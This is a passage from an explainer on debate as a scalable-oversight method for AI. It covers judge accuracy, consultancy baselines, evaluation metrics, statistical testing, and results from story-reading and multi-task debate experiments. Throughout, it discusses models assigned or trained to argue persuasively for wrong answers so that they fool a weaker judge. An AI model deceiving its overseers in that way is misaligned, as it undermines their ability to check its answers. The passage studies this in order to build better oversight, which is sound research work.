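An experimenter can test the later rounds by showing the judge only the proposed solution and the critic's opening assessment. Elasky and colleagues did this and found that dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. They point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which their experiment didn't cover.

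Judges who read a debate are often less accurate than the debaters would be if they answered directly. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, for example, the debate judge was about 17 points less accurate than the source-text judge, which could read what the debaters read. This gap shows how much accuracy is lost by supervising an honest model through debate. Debate can still be useful, because people want to supervise a model when they can't assume that it will answer honestly.

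In the critic form of debate, the experimenter should also score the critic's own verdicts. If the judge is no more accurate than the critic, it has passed on the critic's assessment without improving it. Using the critic's verdict directly would then be just as accurate and take less work, as long as the critic can be trusted.

### Consultants who have to argue for the wrong answer

Since an ordinary consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

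½(c + 1 − w),

where *c* is how often the judge believes a consultant defending the correct answer and *w* is how often it believes one defending the wrong answer.

Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer 95 percent of the time when it is right and 85 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 55 percent. Now suppose the consultant chooses its own answer and chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. If its arguments are as persuasive as before, the judge is right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 87 percent of cases. A debate that gave 76 percent accuracy would be 21 points more accurate than the first setup and 11 points less accurate than the second, although the judge is equally gullible in both.

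The 87 percent isn't a sign of good judgement either, since a judge who simply accepted every answer would score 90.

Gullible judges make ordinary consultancy an especially weak baseline. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, even before they trained the consultant to persuade it. They therefore made the test of consultancy fairer by training the judge on human verdicts, so that its probabilities better reflected the 50 percent chance that a consultant was lying. An experimenter who can't train the judge can at least tell it about that chance and report *c* and *w* separately.

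### Letting the consultant choose

In *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is trained on how convincing the judge finds its case. After training, the experimenter takes the consultant's choice as the final answer, without asking the judge.

Letting the consultant choose its side could work even if the model has no tendency to be honest. If the judge finds the best case for the truth more convincing than the best case for the lie, the consultant gets more reward by arguing for the truth. Roger argues that this is nearly always a better use of an untrusted expert than assigning it a side at random, so debate researchers should check whether their protocol beats it.

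Open consultancy may even beat debate if the judge is erratic. Suppose true answers are on average 2 points more convincing than false ones, but how convincing each case is varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge that picks the more convincing case is then right only about 56 percent of the time. A consultant that can't predict the random part does best by choosing the truth every time. Roger acknowledges that these assumptions are somewhat unrealistic. One of them is that a case is just as convincing when the judge also sees an opposing case.

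Because an open consultant chooses its own answer, it can also work on the problem first and then defend whatever it finds. If the answer depends on a long calculation, a debater assigned the wrong side has little reason to do the calculation honestly, because the result would hurt its case.

Roger gave a 70 percent chance that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the story questions if experimenters trained the consultant. Experiments described as open consultancy don't necessarily test this prediction. Elasky and colleagues, for example, don't train their consultant to persuade, and they let the judge give the verdict. Their version measures how well a judge can assess a model that mostly gives its best answer.

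### The case for random assignment

A researcher behind the earlier consultancy experiments replied to Roger that random assignment was meant to make the judge start from an even chance, never as a practical way of getting answers. A judge who hears from a model that is right 90 percent of the time can score 90 percent by deferring to the model, without supervising anything. That makes it hard to tell how much useful information the judge got from the arguments. Roger accepted that random assignment makes sense as a "debugging baseline", but not as the alternative that debate has to beat in practice.

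The same reply proposed that experimenters compare an open consultant with a debater that can also choose which answer to defend. This is fairer because a model trained through debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Comparing the consultant with a debater assigned a random answer gives the consultant an advantage unrelated to the absence of an opponent.

Khan, who led the story experiments, disagreed with Roger more fundamentally. A consultant could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who hears only one argument may accept it. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose. How convincing an argument is therefore depends on the protocol, and nothing guarantees that the truth is more convincing when the judge hears only one side. On questions where the lie is more convincing, a consultant trained to persuade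 will choose the lie every time, whereas a consultant assigned a side at random will argue for the truth half the time.

This disagreement is partly about which future system the experiment represents. Current models usually argue for the right answer when given the choice, which raises the open consultancy baseline. Random assignment removes that advantage and shows what happens when the model argues for something false, which is the case debate is meant to handle. But a practical user would never assign a model the wrong answer on purpose, so beating random assignment is not enough to recommend debate for everyday use. An experiment needs both baselines if it claims both that debate helps when a model argues for something false and that debate is worth using in everyday practice.

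A similar objection applies to a critic that may agree with the solution, as in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. In an online discussion of the results, another debate researcher argued that this format isn't really adversarial and amounts to giving the grader extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was collaborative and said they also planned to train models in adversarial debate. The results so far support a claim about getting better assessments from models that are trying to help, but they don't show that the format would work with a critic that is trying to mislead.

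### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy to measure supervision. They imagine a protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics questions more than 90 percent of the time, so this protocol would score very well without any supervision.

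They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a lie. If the judge gives the true answer the probability p(true) after hearing a model defend it, and gives the false answer p(false) after hearing the model defend that instead, the agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

With the earlier figures of 80 and 60 percent, this is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The judge believes both consultants, so its accuracy is 50 percent, but a model trained on these scores would still score higher by telling the truth. Consultancy therefore looks worthless when measured by accuracy, even though it gives a useful training signal in this case.

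The two probabilities come from two different conversations, so they needn't add up to 100 percent. They do in a debate between identical models that speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter is scoring. The agent score difference then depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the right answer. This new measure mainly changes how debate compares with one-sided protocols.

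A model rewarded for agreeing with a blind judge has an incentive to defend whatever the judge already believes. If the judge assigns 60 percent probability to the right answer and 40 percent to the wrong one, the agent score difference is log 0.6 − log 0.4, or about 0.41. A protocol with a smaller difference encourages honesty less than the judge's unaided opinion would.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the models arguing to it had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Debate gave the largest difference, consultancy gave a smaller one than the blind judge did, and a single argument that the judge couldn't question was no better than the blind judge. The experiment used a small sample and only one judge model, so its results mainly illustrate the method.

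The average agent score difference can also be positive even when lying scores higher on some questions. Suppose the difference is 0.5 on 80 percent of questions and −0.5 on the rest. The average is 0.3, but a model that can tell the two kinds apart will lie on a fifth of the questions. It therefore helps to report how often the difference is positive as well as its average. The measure also assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie without being told to, as do other debate experiments with assigned answers.

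### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Youden's J

Accuracy is easy to interpret when the judge chooses between one right and one wrong option presented in random order. In the critic form of debate, a judge can score well on accuracy by accepting everything, so Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1.

Macro-F1 starts from two figures for each verdict. Precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant solutions that the judge found. The F1 score combines them:

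F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8 percent. For the verdict "correct", precision is 0.608 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.756. The judge never outputs "incorrect", so F1 for that verdict is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.378.

Youden's J is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. It is 0 for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect judge. Four invented judges show how the measures differ when 60.8 percent of solutions are correct:

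| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60.8% | 0.378 | 0 |
| Accepts 90 percent of solutions at random | 58.6% | 0.442 | 0 |
| Accepts 50 percent of solutions at random | 50.0% | 0.494 | 0 |
| Accepts 90 percent of correct and 50 percent of incorrect solutions | 74.3% | 0.707 | 0.4 |

The first three judges know nothing about the solutions, but accuracy ranks the one that accepts everything highest and macro-F1 ranks it lowest.

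The researcher's other objection in the online discussion was a worry that macro-F1 favoured debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more solutions and macro-F1 penalises an uneven split between accepting and rejecting. As an example, the researcher compared two judges that guess at random, one accepting 50 percent of solutions and the other 90 percent, and gave their scores as 0.5 and 0.18. When half of the solutions are correct, the second judge's macro-F1 is actually about 0.40, so the bias is real but smaller than the example suggested.

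The reply estimated the bias for the Qwen judge on programming problems. This judge accepted 79.0 percent of solutions in debate and 86.4 percent in consultancy. Accepting solutions at random at these rates would have given macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, so the uneven split could explain a difference of about 0.01. The measured difference between debate and consultancy was 0.14. Debate also had a significant advantage by Youden's J for the pairs of models where it had gained in macro-F1.

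The choice of measure still affects how large the gain looks. For the same judge, debate's advantage over consultancy was 7.6 percentage points in accuracy and 14.3 points in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the gain in J was about 0.29. The sizes of gains in different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same measure.

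The reply also attributed the figures of 60.8 percent and 0.378 to an actual judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which it said always agreed with the consultant. But the results posted with the reply list a macro-F1 of 0.615 for Opus 4.5 in consultancy, not 0.378. The calculation is correct for a judge that always agrees, but Opus 4.5 can't have been one.

A judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions and its rate of rejecting right ones are worth reporting separately, because no single number shows which errors the judge makes. The distinction also matters if the verdicts will be used to reward a model in training, since accepting a wrong solution teaches the model something false, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

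### Performance gap recovered

The performance gap recovered is debate's gain in accuracy over the blind judge, as a share of the gap between the blind judge and an upper reference. When there is no hidden text, and so no source-text judge, an experimenter can use the stronger model's accuracy as the upper reference. The experimenter should state this, because the resulting percentage means something different.

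The measure becomes unstable when the blind judge is already close to the upper reference. Each extra percentage point of debate accuracy adds 100 divided by the gap. In the story experiment, the gap was 44.5 points, so one more point for debate added about 2 percentage points to the result. With a gap of 3 points, it adds 33:

| Blind | Debate | Upper reference | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
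| 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| 48% | 76.6% | 92.5% | 64% |
| 85% | 86% | 88% | 33% |
| 85% | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| 85% | 89% | 88% | 133% |

An accuracy of about 86 percent on 200 questions has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so repeating one experiment could easily produce the last three rows. The other two accuracies are also uncertain, which adds to the problem. If the upper reference scored 84 percent by chance, the gap would be negative, and a debate that helped the judge would get a negative score.

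Papers should always report the raw accuracies next to the percentage. If the confidence interval for the gap includes or nearly includes zero, it is better not to calculate the percentage.

### A paired test on 200 questions

Suppose a blind judge gets 124 of 200 questions right (62 percent), and the same judge gets 140 right (70 percent) after reading debates. Whether chance could easily produce this gain of 16 depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

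| | Debate judge right | Debate judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind judge right** | 106 | 18 |
| **Blind judge wrong** | 34 | 42 |

The 148 questions on which both judges were right or both were wrong can't show which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 52. If debate made no difference to accuracy, gains and losses would be equally likely, so about 26 of the 52 should be gains. The test statistic is

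(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (34 − 18)² / 52 = 4.92.

A value this large would come up by chance about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). An exact version of the test, which is better when few answers change, gives about 4 percent.

Now suppose debate corrected 60 answers and spoiled 44. The accuracies are still 62 and 70 percent, but the statistic is 16² / 104 = 2.46, and p is about 0.12. The same 8-point gain is much weaker evidence because 16 more corrections than spoiled answers is less surprising when so many answers change.

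The confidence intervals show this too. With *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(gains + losses − (gains − losses)²/n) / n.

With 34 gains and 18 losses, the standard error of the gain is 3.6 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. With 60 gains and 44 losses, the standard error is 5.1 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to 18 points.

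Comparing 62 with 70 percent as if they came from different questions, ignoring the pairing, would give a p of about 0.09 in both cases. Pairing usually helps because both judges tend to find the same questions easy. If their errors were unrelated, about 90 of the 200 answers would differ. The case with 104 changes is therefore unusual, and would suggest that the debates especially reduced accuracy on questions the blind judge could answer.

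If the judge's result changes on about a quarter of the questions, an experiment with 200 questions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 10 points. The same chance of detecting a gain of 8 points requires about 320 questions, and a gain of 3 points requires about 2,300. Many debate experiments are too small to detect these smaller gains reliably, so a result without statistical significance often means only that a large gain is unlikely. Elasky and colleagues interpret their own results this way, having found no significant gain for two pairs of models and calculated that they could reliably have detected only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points in macro-F1.

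McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong answer per question in each condition. If the judge answers in both orders and can score one half, or if the measure is macro-F1, a paired bootstrap works instead. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the conditions for that set. Elasky and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95 percent of the differences as a confidence interval. Each draw has to keep a question's blind and debate results together, or the advantage of pairing is lost.

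### Questions and judges that are not independent

These tests assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same story often aren't. If debaters find a story easy to quote, debate will probably help the judge on all of its questions. Suppose the 200 questions come from 50 stories with four questions each, and the gains within a story have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average gain is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what it would be with independent questions, so the 200 questions give only as much information as 125 independent ones. In the example with 34 gains and 18 losses, p would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.08. Drawing whole stories in the bootstrap, instead of single questions, accounts for this correlation.

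Repeated verdicts on one question cause a similar problem. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts in their main test, but on only 47 questions. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, 47 questions would still leave a margin of error of about 7 points, however many people answered each one. Treating the 953 verdicts as independent would give a margin of about 3 points.

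Judges also differ in skill. If each judge answers many questions, an experimenter who wants to generalise to new people should resample both judges and questions in the bootstrap, or use a statistical model that allows for differences among judges and among questions. More verdicts from the same 20 people make the result more precise for those 20, but give little information about anyone else.

A language model that votes many times on each question is still a single judge, so its votes should be combined into one score per question before the test. Testing several judge models shows whether the gain depends on the model, and reporting each one separately is clearer than pooling their verdicts.

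### Testing many comparisons

Using several judges, tasks and baselines in one experiment makes a false positive more likely. If debate had no effect anywhere, five independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time, and thirty would do so 79 percent of the time.

The Holm correction is a simple remedy. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/5, or 0.01, the next below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. The first p-value that fails and all those after it count as not significant. For the comparison between debate and consultancy, Elasky and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for two pairs of models, and 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930 for the others. The third must be below 0.0167 and passes, while the fourth must be below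 0.025 and fails, so three of the five gains remain significant.

The paper reports about 30 comparisons, with no correction for multiple comparisons across all of them. This is reasonable if readers treat the secondary results as exploratory. Naming the main comparison before running the experiment helps prevent experimenters from later choosing whichever baseline, task or measure happened to favour debate.

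A related mistake is to conclude that debate beats consultancy because only debate's gain over the blind judge is statistically significant. The gain could have p = 0.03 for debate and p = 0.12 for consultancy even if the two gains are almost the same size. Only a direct test of debate against consultancy on the same questions can support the conclusion.

### Tuning only the debate prompt

A statistical test can't correct for a baseline that received less care. If an experimenter tries twenty debate prompts and one blind prompt, the difference may be highly significant and still come from the extra tuning on the debate prompts.

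Elasky and colleagues' simpler judge prompt halved debate's advantage over consultancy and also cut its advantage over the answer-only judge from 17 points to 10. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. Without these and two other instructions, the answer-only judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while the score with a full debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. They had written the simpler prompt to fix mistakes the judge made in full debates, and were surprised to find that the baseline had been weak. Further work on the baseline might shrink even the 10-point gain.

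Tuning debaters to win is less risky than tuning a judge to be accurate. Khan and colleagues adjusted their debaters' prompts to win more debates, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. This could make a debater more persuasive without making the judge more accurate, so a rise in accuracy is still informative. An experimenter who adjusts the judge's prompt until its accuracy rises is using the answer key to improve one of the conditions.

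A fair procedure is to try the same number of prompts in each condition on practice questions, then run only the best ones on new questions. Publishing the rejected prompts with their practice scores lets readers see how much of the gain depends on how the prompts are worded.

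## Results when the judge cannot read the source text

From 2022 to 2024, several experiments tested debate on the same collection of stories, with conflicting results. The first two found that arguments for both answers didn't help human judges. By early 2024, model judges were scoring almost 28 points higher with a debate than without one. The baseline had also changed. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments could still look at the story, but in the later comparison they could not.

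### The stories and the quotation check

Writers who had read the whole text wrote the questions in QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") and tried to make the wrong options tempting. Some annotators then answered each question with unlimited time, and others had 45 seconds with the text. Annotators also rated whether the question had a clear answer and how much of the text a reader would need.

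Experimenters use these ratings to find questions that careful readers get right and hurried ones get wrong. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time had answered it correctly. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the source text could answer, because a single quotation would have ended the debate.

Khan and colleagues used a tool that marks verified quotations for the judge. It ignores differences in punctuation and capitalization but rejects a quotation with one word changed. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations for the judge and limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn, so quotations could reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story per round.

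The check proves that the quoted words are in the story, but a debater can still misread them. One QuALITY question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. In an early experiment, the writers on both sides quoted the same line, where the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the other argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. A judge without the story has to decide which reading goes too far, and no quotation can prove that bounty hunters are never mentioned.

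### Ninety seconds with the story

Researchers at New York University first tested debates with a single round of arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

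The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments. No worker saw the same question twice. The paper gives their accuracy separately according to which annotators had found the wrong option tempting:

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
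|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried annotators | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried annotators only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The three conditions ranked in the same order when the researchers used the majority verdict of the three workers on each question. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

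None of these judges was blind. In 90 seconds, a person reading 250 words a minute can read fewer than 400 words of a 5,000-word story, but can also search it for a name or phrase. The condition that did best already contained part of a debate, since each side had chosen its own snippets. The experiment therefore shows that written arguments added nothing to evidence the two sides had selected, but not whether a transcript would help someone with no access to the story.

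Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they tested this by hiring writers to attack the existing arguments. The new judges, the best 16 of 32 freelancers, had up to five minutes per judgement with the story and the snippets, and could abstain.

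Under a bonus scheme that made answering worthwhile only at 60 percent confidence or higher, judges who saw no arguments answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly and 17.5 percent incorrectly. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2 percent correctly and 20.7 percent incorrectly. The difference disappeared under a stricter scheme with a 75 percent threshold, where judges in both conditions were right on about 83 percent of the questions they answered. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

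Poorly written arguments probably don't explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments, and both sides averaged above 7 out of 10. Most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But with only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. It again had no blind condition, nor even one without snippets.

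### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debate team. The researchers repeated both debate and consultancy with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were always people.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
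| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04), but the evidence for this gap is weaker than that result suggests. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to about 20 points, and it assumes that the sessions were independent, although many shared a story or a question. The two formats also covered different periods, because data collection began in February 2023 but Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy baseline only in June. The mix of debaters changed over those months. They report partial checks for these problems.

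With GPT-4, debate and consultancy were statistically indistinguishable, largely because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. GPT-4's weakness at deception made consultancy look better, so this result is a bad reason to prefer consultancy for more capable models.

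Michael and colleagues ran no separate blind condition, but their judges' starting probabilities were nearly even, so blind accuracy probably wasn't far above 50 percent. If it was 50 percent and the most a judge could score was 92.5 percent, as the researchers estimate, then the judges' 84 percent accuracy in human debate closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50) = 80 percent of the gap between those two figures. Consultancy closed 56 percent.

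### Model debaters that persuade better

Khan and colleagues were the first of these groups to report a full blind condition for both model and human judges. Their debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, with the most persuasive of 16 drafts chosen for every argument, and were also much stronger than the GPT-4 debaters of a few months earlier.

Model judges were 48 percent accurate when blind, 54 percent with consultancy and 76 percent with debate. Human judges were 60, 78 and 88 percent accurate in the same conditions. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

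The paper's larger claim is that persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from several models with different amounts of selection and revision, and rated each by how often it won. Debaters won more when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate if that debater had a higher rating. Calculating the ratings didn't require knowing the right answers, so the result suggests that an overseer could improve debaters without an answer key.

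Consultants showed the reverse pattern. As selection made them more persuasive, they improved most at defending wrong answers, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made these models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, although on a different set of 32 questions.

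Human judges' confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. In debates, the judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those.

For people, the performance gap recovered depends heavily on the upper reference, because Khan and colleagues never ran the source-text condition with them. They cite 89 percent from the QuALITY annotators instead, which they consider a lower bound:

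| Judge | Upper reference | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.5%, measured | 13% | 62% |
| People | 89%, QuALITY annotators | 62% | 97% |
| People | 92.5%, estimate by Michael and colleagues | 55% | 86% |
| People | 100%, perfect reading | 45% | 70% |

The 97 percent is almost certainly too high. The annotators had four options, while the debate judges had two, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all annotators without time pressure had answered correctly. A person reading these stories without time pressure would probably score well above 89 percent. Between 70 and 86 percent is more plausible for human judges, though that range depends on a blind score from different questions.

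### Trained debaters

Training, like better prompts and selection, can make debaters more persuasive. Radhakrishnan's 2023 update from Anthropic used the same reading test. According to Khan and colleagues, it trained debaters by reinforcement learning and used a single turn of debate, with no human judges. It therefore can't confirm the gains with human judges, and neither debater could answer the other.

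Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants to persuade didn't reliably help their judges. In single-turn consultancies, judges' accuracy rose slightly with the consultant's strength, but the trend was not statistically significant.

One worry about such gains is that they might come only from easy questions. Arnesen and colleagues split their questions by difficulty to check:

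| Format | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate leads ordinary consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, double consultancy, where the judge reads both cases but no rebuttals, achieves nearly all of that gain. On hard questions, debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points. Rebuttals may therefore matter more on hard questions, but this is a guess from one small difference.

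Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for one-turn debates. Judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-turn ones, even though they saw less of the story. This is further evidence against the idea that rebuttal helps judges.

### How much the missing blind judges matter

When the answer is in a story the judge cannot read, omitting the blind-judge baseline does little harm to the basic claim that a transcript helps, because 84 percent accuracy over 154 debates is far above what even lucky guessing would produce. Letting a blind judge reason and vote wouldn't close a gap that large, since neither supplies the missing text. Khan and colleagues' blind model judge reasoned but didn't vote.

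Omitting the blind baseline matters more for estimating the size of the gain than for comparing formats. Assuming a blind score of 50 percent would have added 10 points to the gain that Khan and colleagues found for human judges. Arnesen and colleagues mainly compare debate with forms of consultancy, so their results are better evidence about the ranking of formats than about how much a judge gains over having no transcript.

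Model judges may also have memorized the stories, which are in the public domain. Michael and colleagues point out that the stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. Each new judge model therefore needs its own blind score.

In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, judges had limited time to read the story. There was no blind condition, which would have shown how much the judges learned from the story in that time and whether arguments help people who have no other source. The null results therefore don't contradict the later gains, which were measured with judges who could not read the source text.

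### Finding evidence or judging it

A sceptic can accept all the later numbers and still object that they provide little evidence about supervision. The judge's accuracy rose when the debaters supplied pieces of a story the judge could not read. A search engine might have had the same effect by retrieving those pieces. On this view, the experiments show only that retrieval works, which nobody doubted.

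Several results fit this objection:

- In the first Parrish experiment, snippets helped and arguments did not.
- When Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotations, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately than when it read quotations and arguments together. It did worst with arguments alone.
- More rounds didn't make model judges more accurate. They did best after one or two, and a weak judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got markedly worse after that.
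- The more persuasive debaters in the tournament also used more verified quotations, so their judges had better evidence to work from.

Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67 percent of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 26 percent, the right answer was hard to show with any quotations.

The usual reply is that two opponents choose the evidence in these experiments, each leaving out whatever hurts their case, so the judge has to work out the truth from two biased selections rather than neutral search results. Someone supervising an AI system that has read far more than they have would be in much the same position.

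The best support for this reply comes from comparing how much text the judges saw. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average, and human debaters only 3.5 percent. If accuracy depended only on how much evidence reached the judge, consultancy should have been more accurate than debate, but it was 10 points less accurate. In just over half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, while an opposing debater would have had every reason to quote it.

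So the opposition between the experts does seem to matter, at least for which evidence they present. The results on the stories give much less support to the idea that judges benefit from following an argument, since bare quotations did better than quotations with an argument attached. People might still need some explanation to make sense of excerpts, which is partly why Khan and colleagues kept the arguments, but they tested the three versions only on a model judge.

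One more baseline would help to settle this. A neutral search tool could pick excerpts of the same total length as the debaters' quotations, and the same judge could answer from those. If the judge did as well with the excerpts as with a debate, the sceptic would be right about these tasks. Neither Parrish and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues ran this baseline.

The quotation check also limits what the gains can show. Khan and colleagues say that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not detect it. Many subjects have no text to search. A model's knowledge may come from its training as a whole, with no passage it could cite, and a string match cannot confirm a flaw in a proof.

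Khan and colleagues ran their experiments mostly between November 2023 and January 2024, when GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest AI judge they could find, and it did worse than human judges. A 2026 model could read a 7,000-token story in seconds, so hiding the story is now useful only to simulate material that is too large or too difficult for the judge.

Experiments that give judge and debaters the same material test the retrieval objection more directly, because the debaters have nothing to retrieve. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave the same judges tasks with and without a hidden article, so debate's advantage can be compared between the two. Elasky and colleagues used no hidden text in their 2026 experiments.

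## Results when the judge sees everything but is the weaker model

Debate's advantage over a blind judge is much smaller when the judge can read everything the debaters can. In several experiments it disappears, and some judges do worse after a debate than alone. The clearest gains come from having a strong critic check a finished solution, and even those depend on which model takes each role.

### Nine tasks in 2024

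Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad comparison. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters for three rounds, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each argument. The five tasks without hidden material covered college subjects, graduate-level science, school mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. This is how debate compared with the blind judge on those tasks and on the three with a hidden article:

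| Judge | Judge can't see the article | Same material for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the ninth task, which used images, debate made no clear difference either (p = 0.11).

The one gain in the right-hand column, GPT-3.5's, is not significant after the Holm correction. Its p-value is at best the third smallest of the four, so it would have to be below 0.025, and it isn't.

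Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, which were copies of itself. With the two remaining judges, debate had a small benefit or none. Khan and colleagues had found much the same in their tests with no text hidden from the judge, where GPT-4 was both judge and debater.

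The blind judge here was easy to beat, since it answered once, without reasoning first, while the debaters reasoned in private before every argument. Letting the judges reason didn't reliably help them, as described earlier. Debate did beat consultancy on these tasks, so an experimenter who had used only consultancy as a baseline would have reported a success.

One possible reason for the weak results is that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for language models. Companies mostly test their models on direct questions and choose training methods that improve the answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training models to judge debates would help.

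The researchers also tested letting a model pick its own side. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer to 84 percent of the questions that had no hidden material. Judges believed an open consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the model, judges rejected many more of its wrong choices but also more of its right ones. The opponent had to disagree even when the model's answer was correct, and the researchers suggested a version in which both sides choose freely.

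Debate also did better than the blind judge in the school mathematics experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, but that experiment measured the reward for honesty, so its result can't be compared with these gains in accuracy.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

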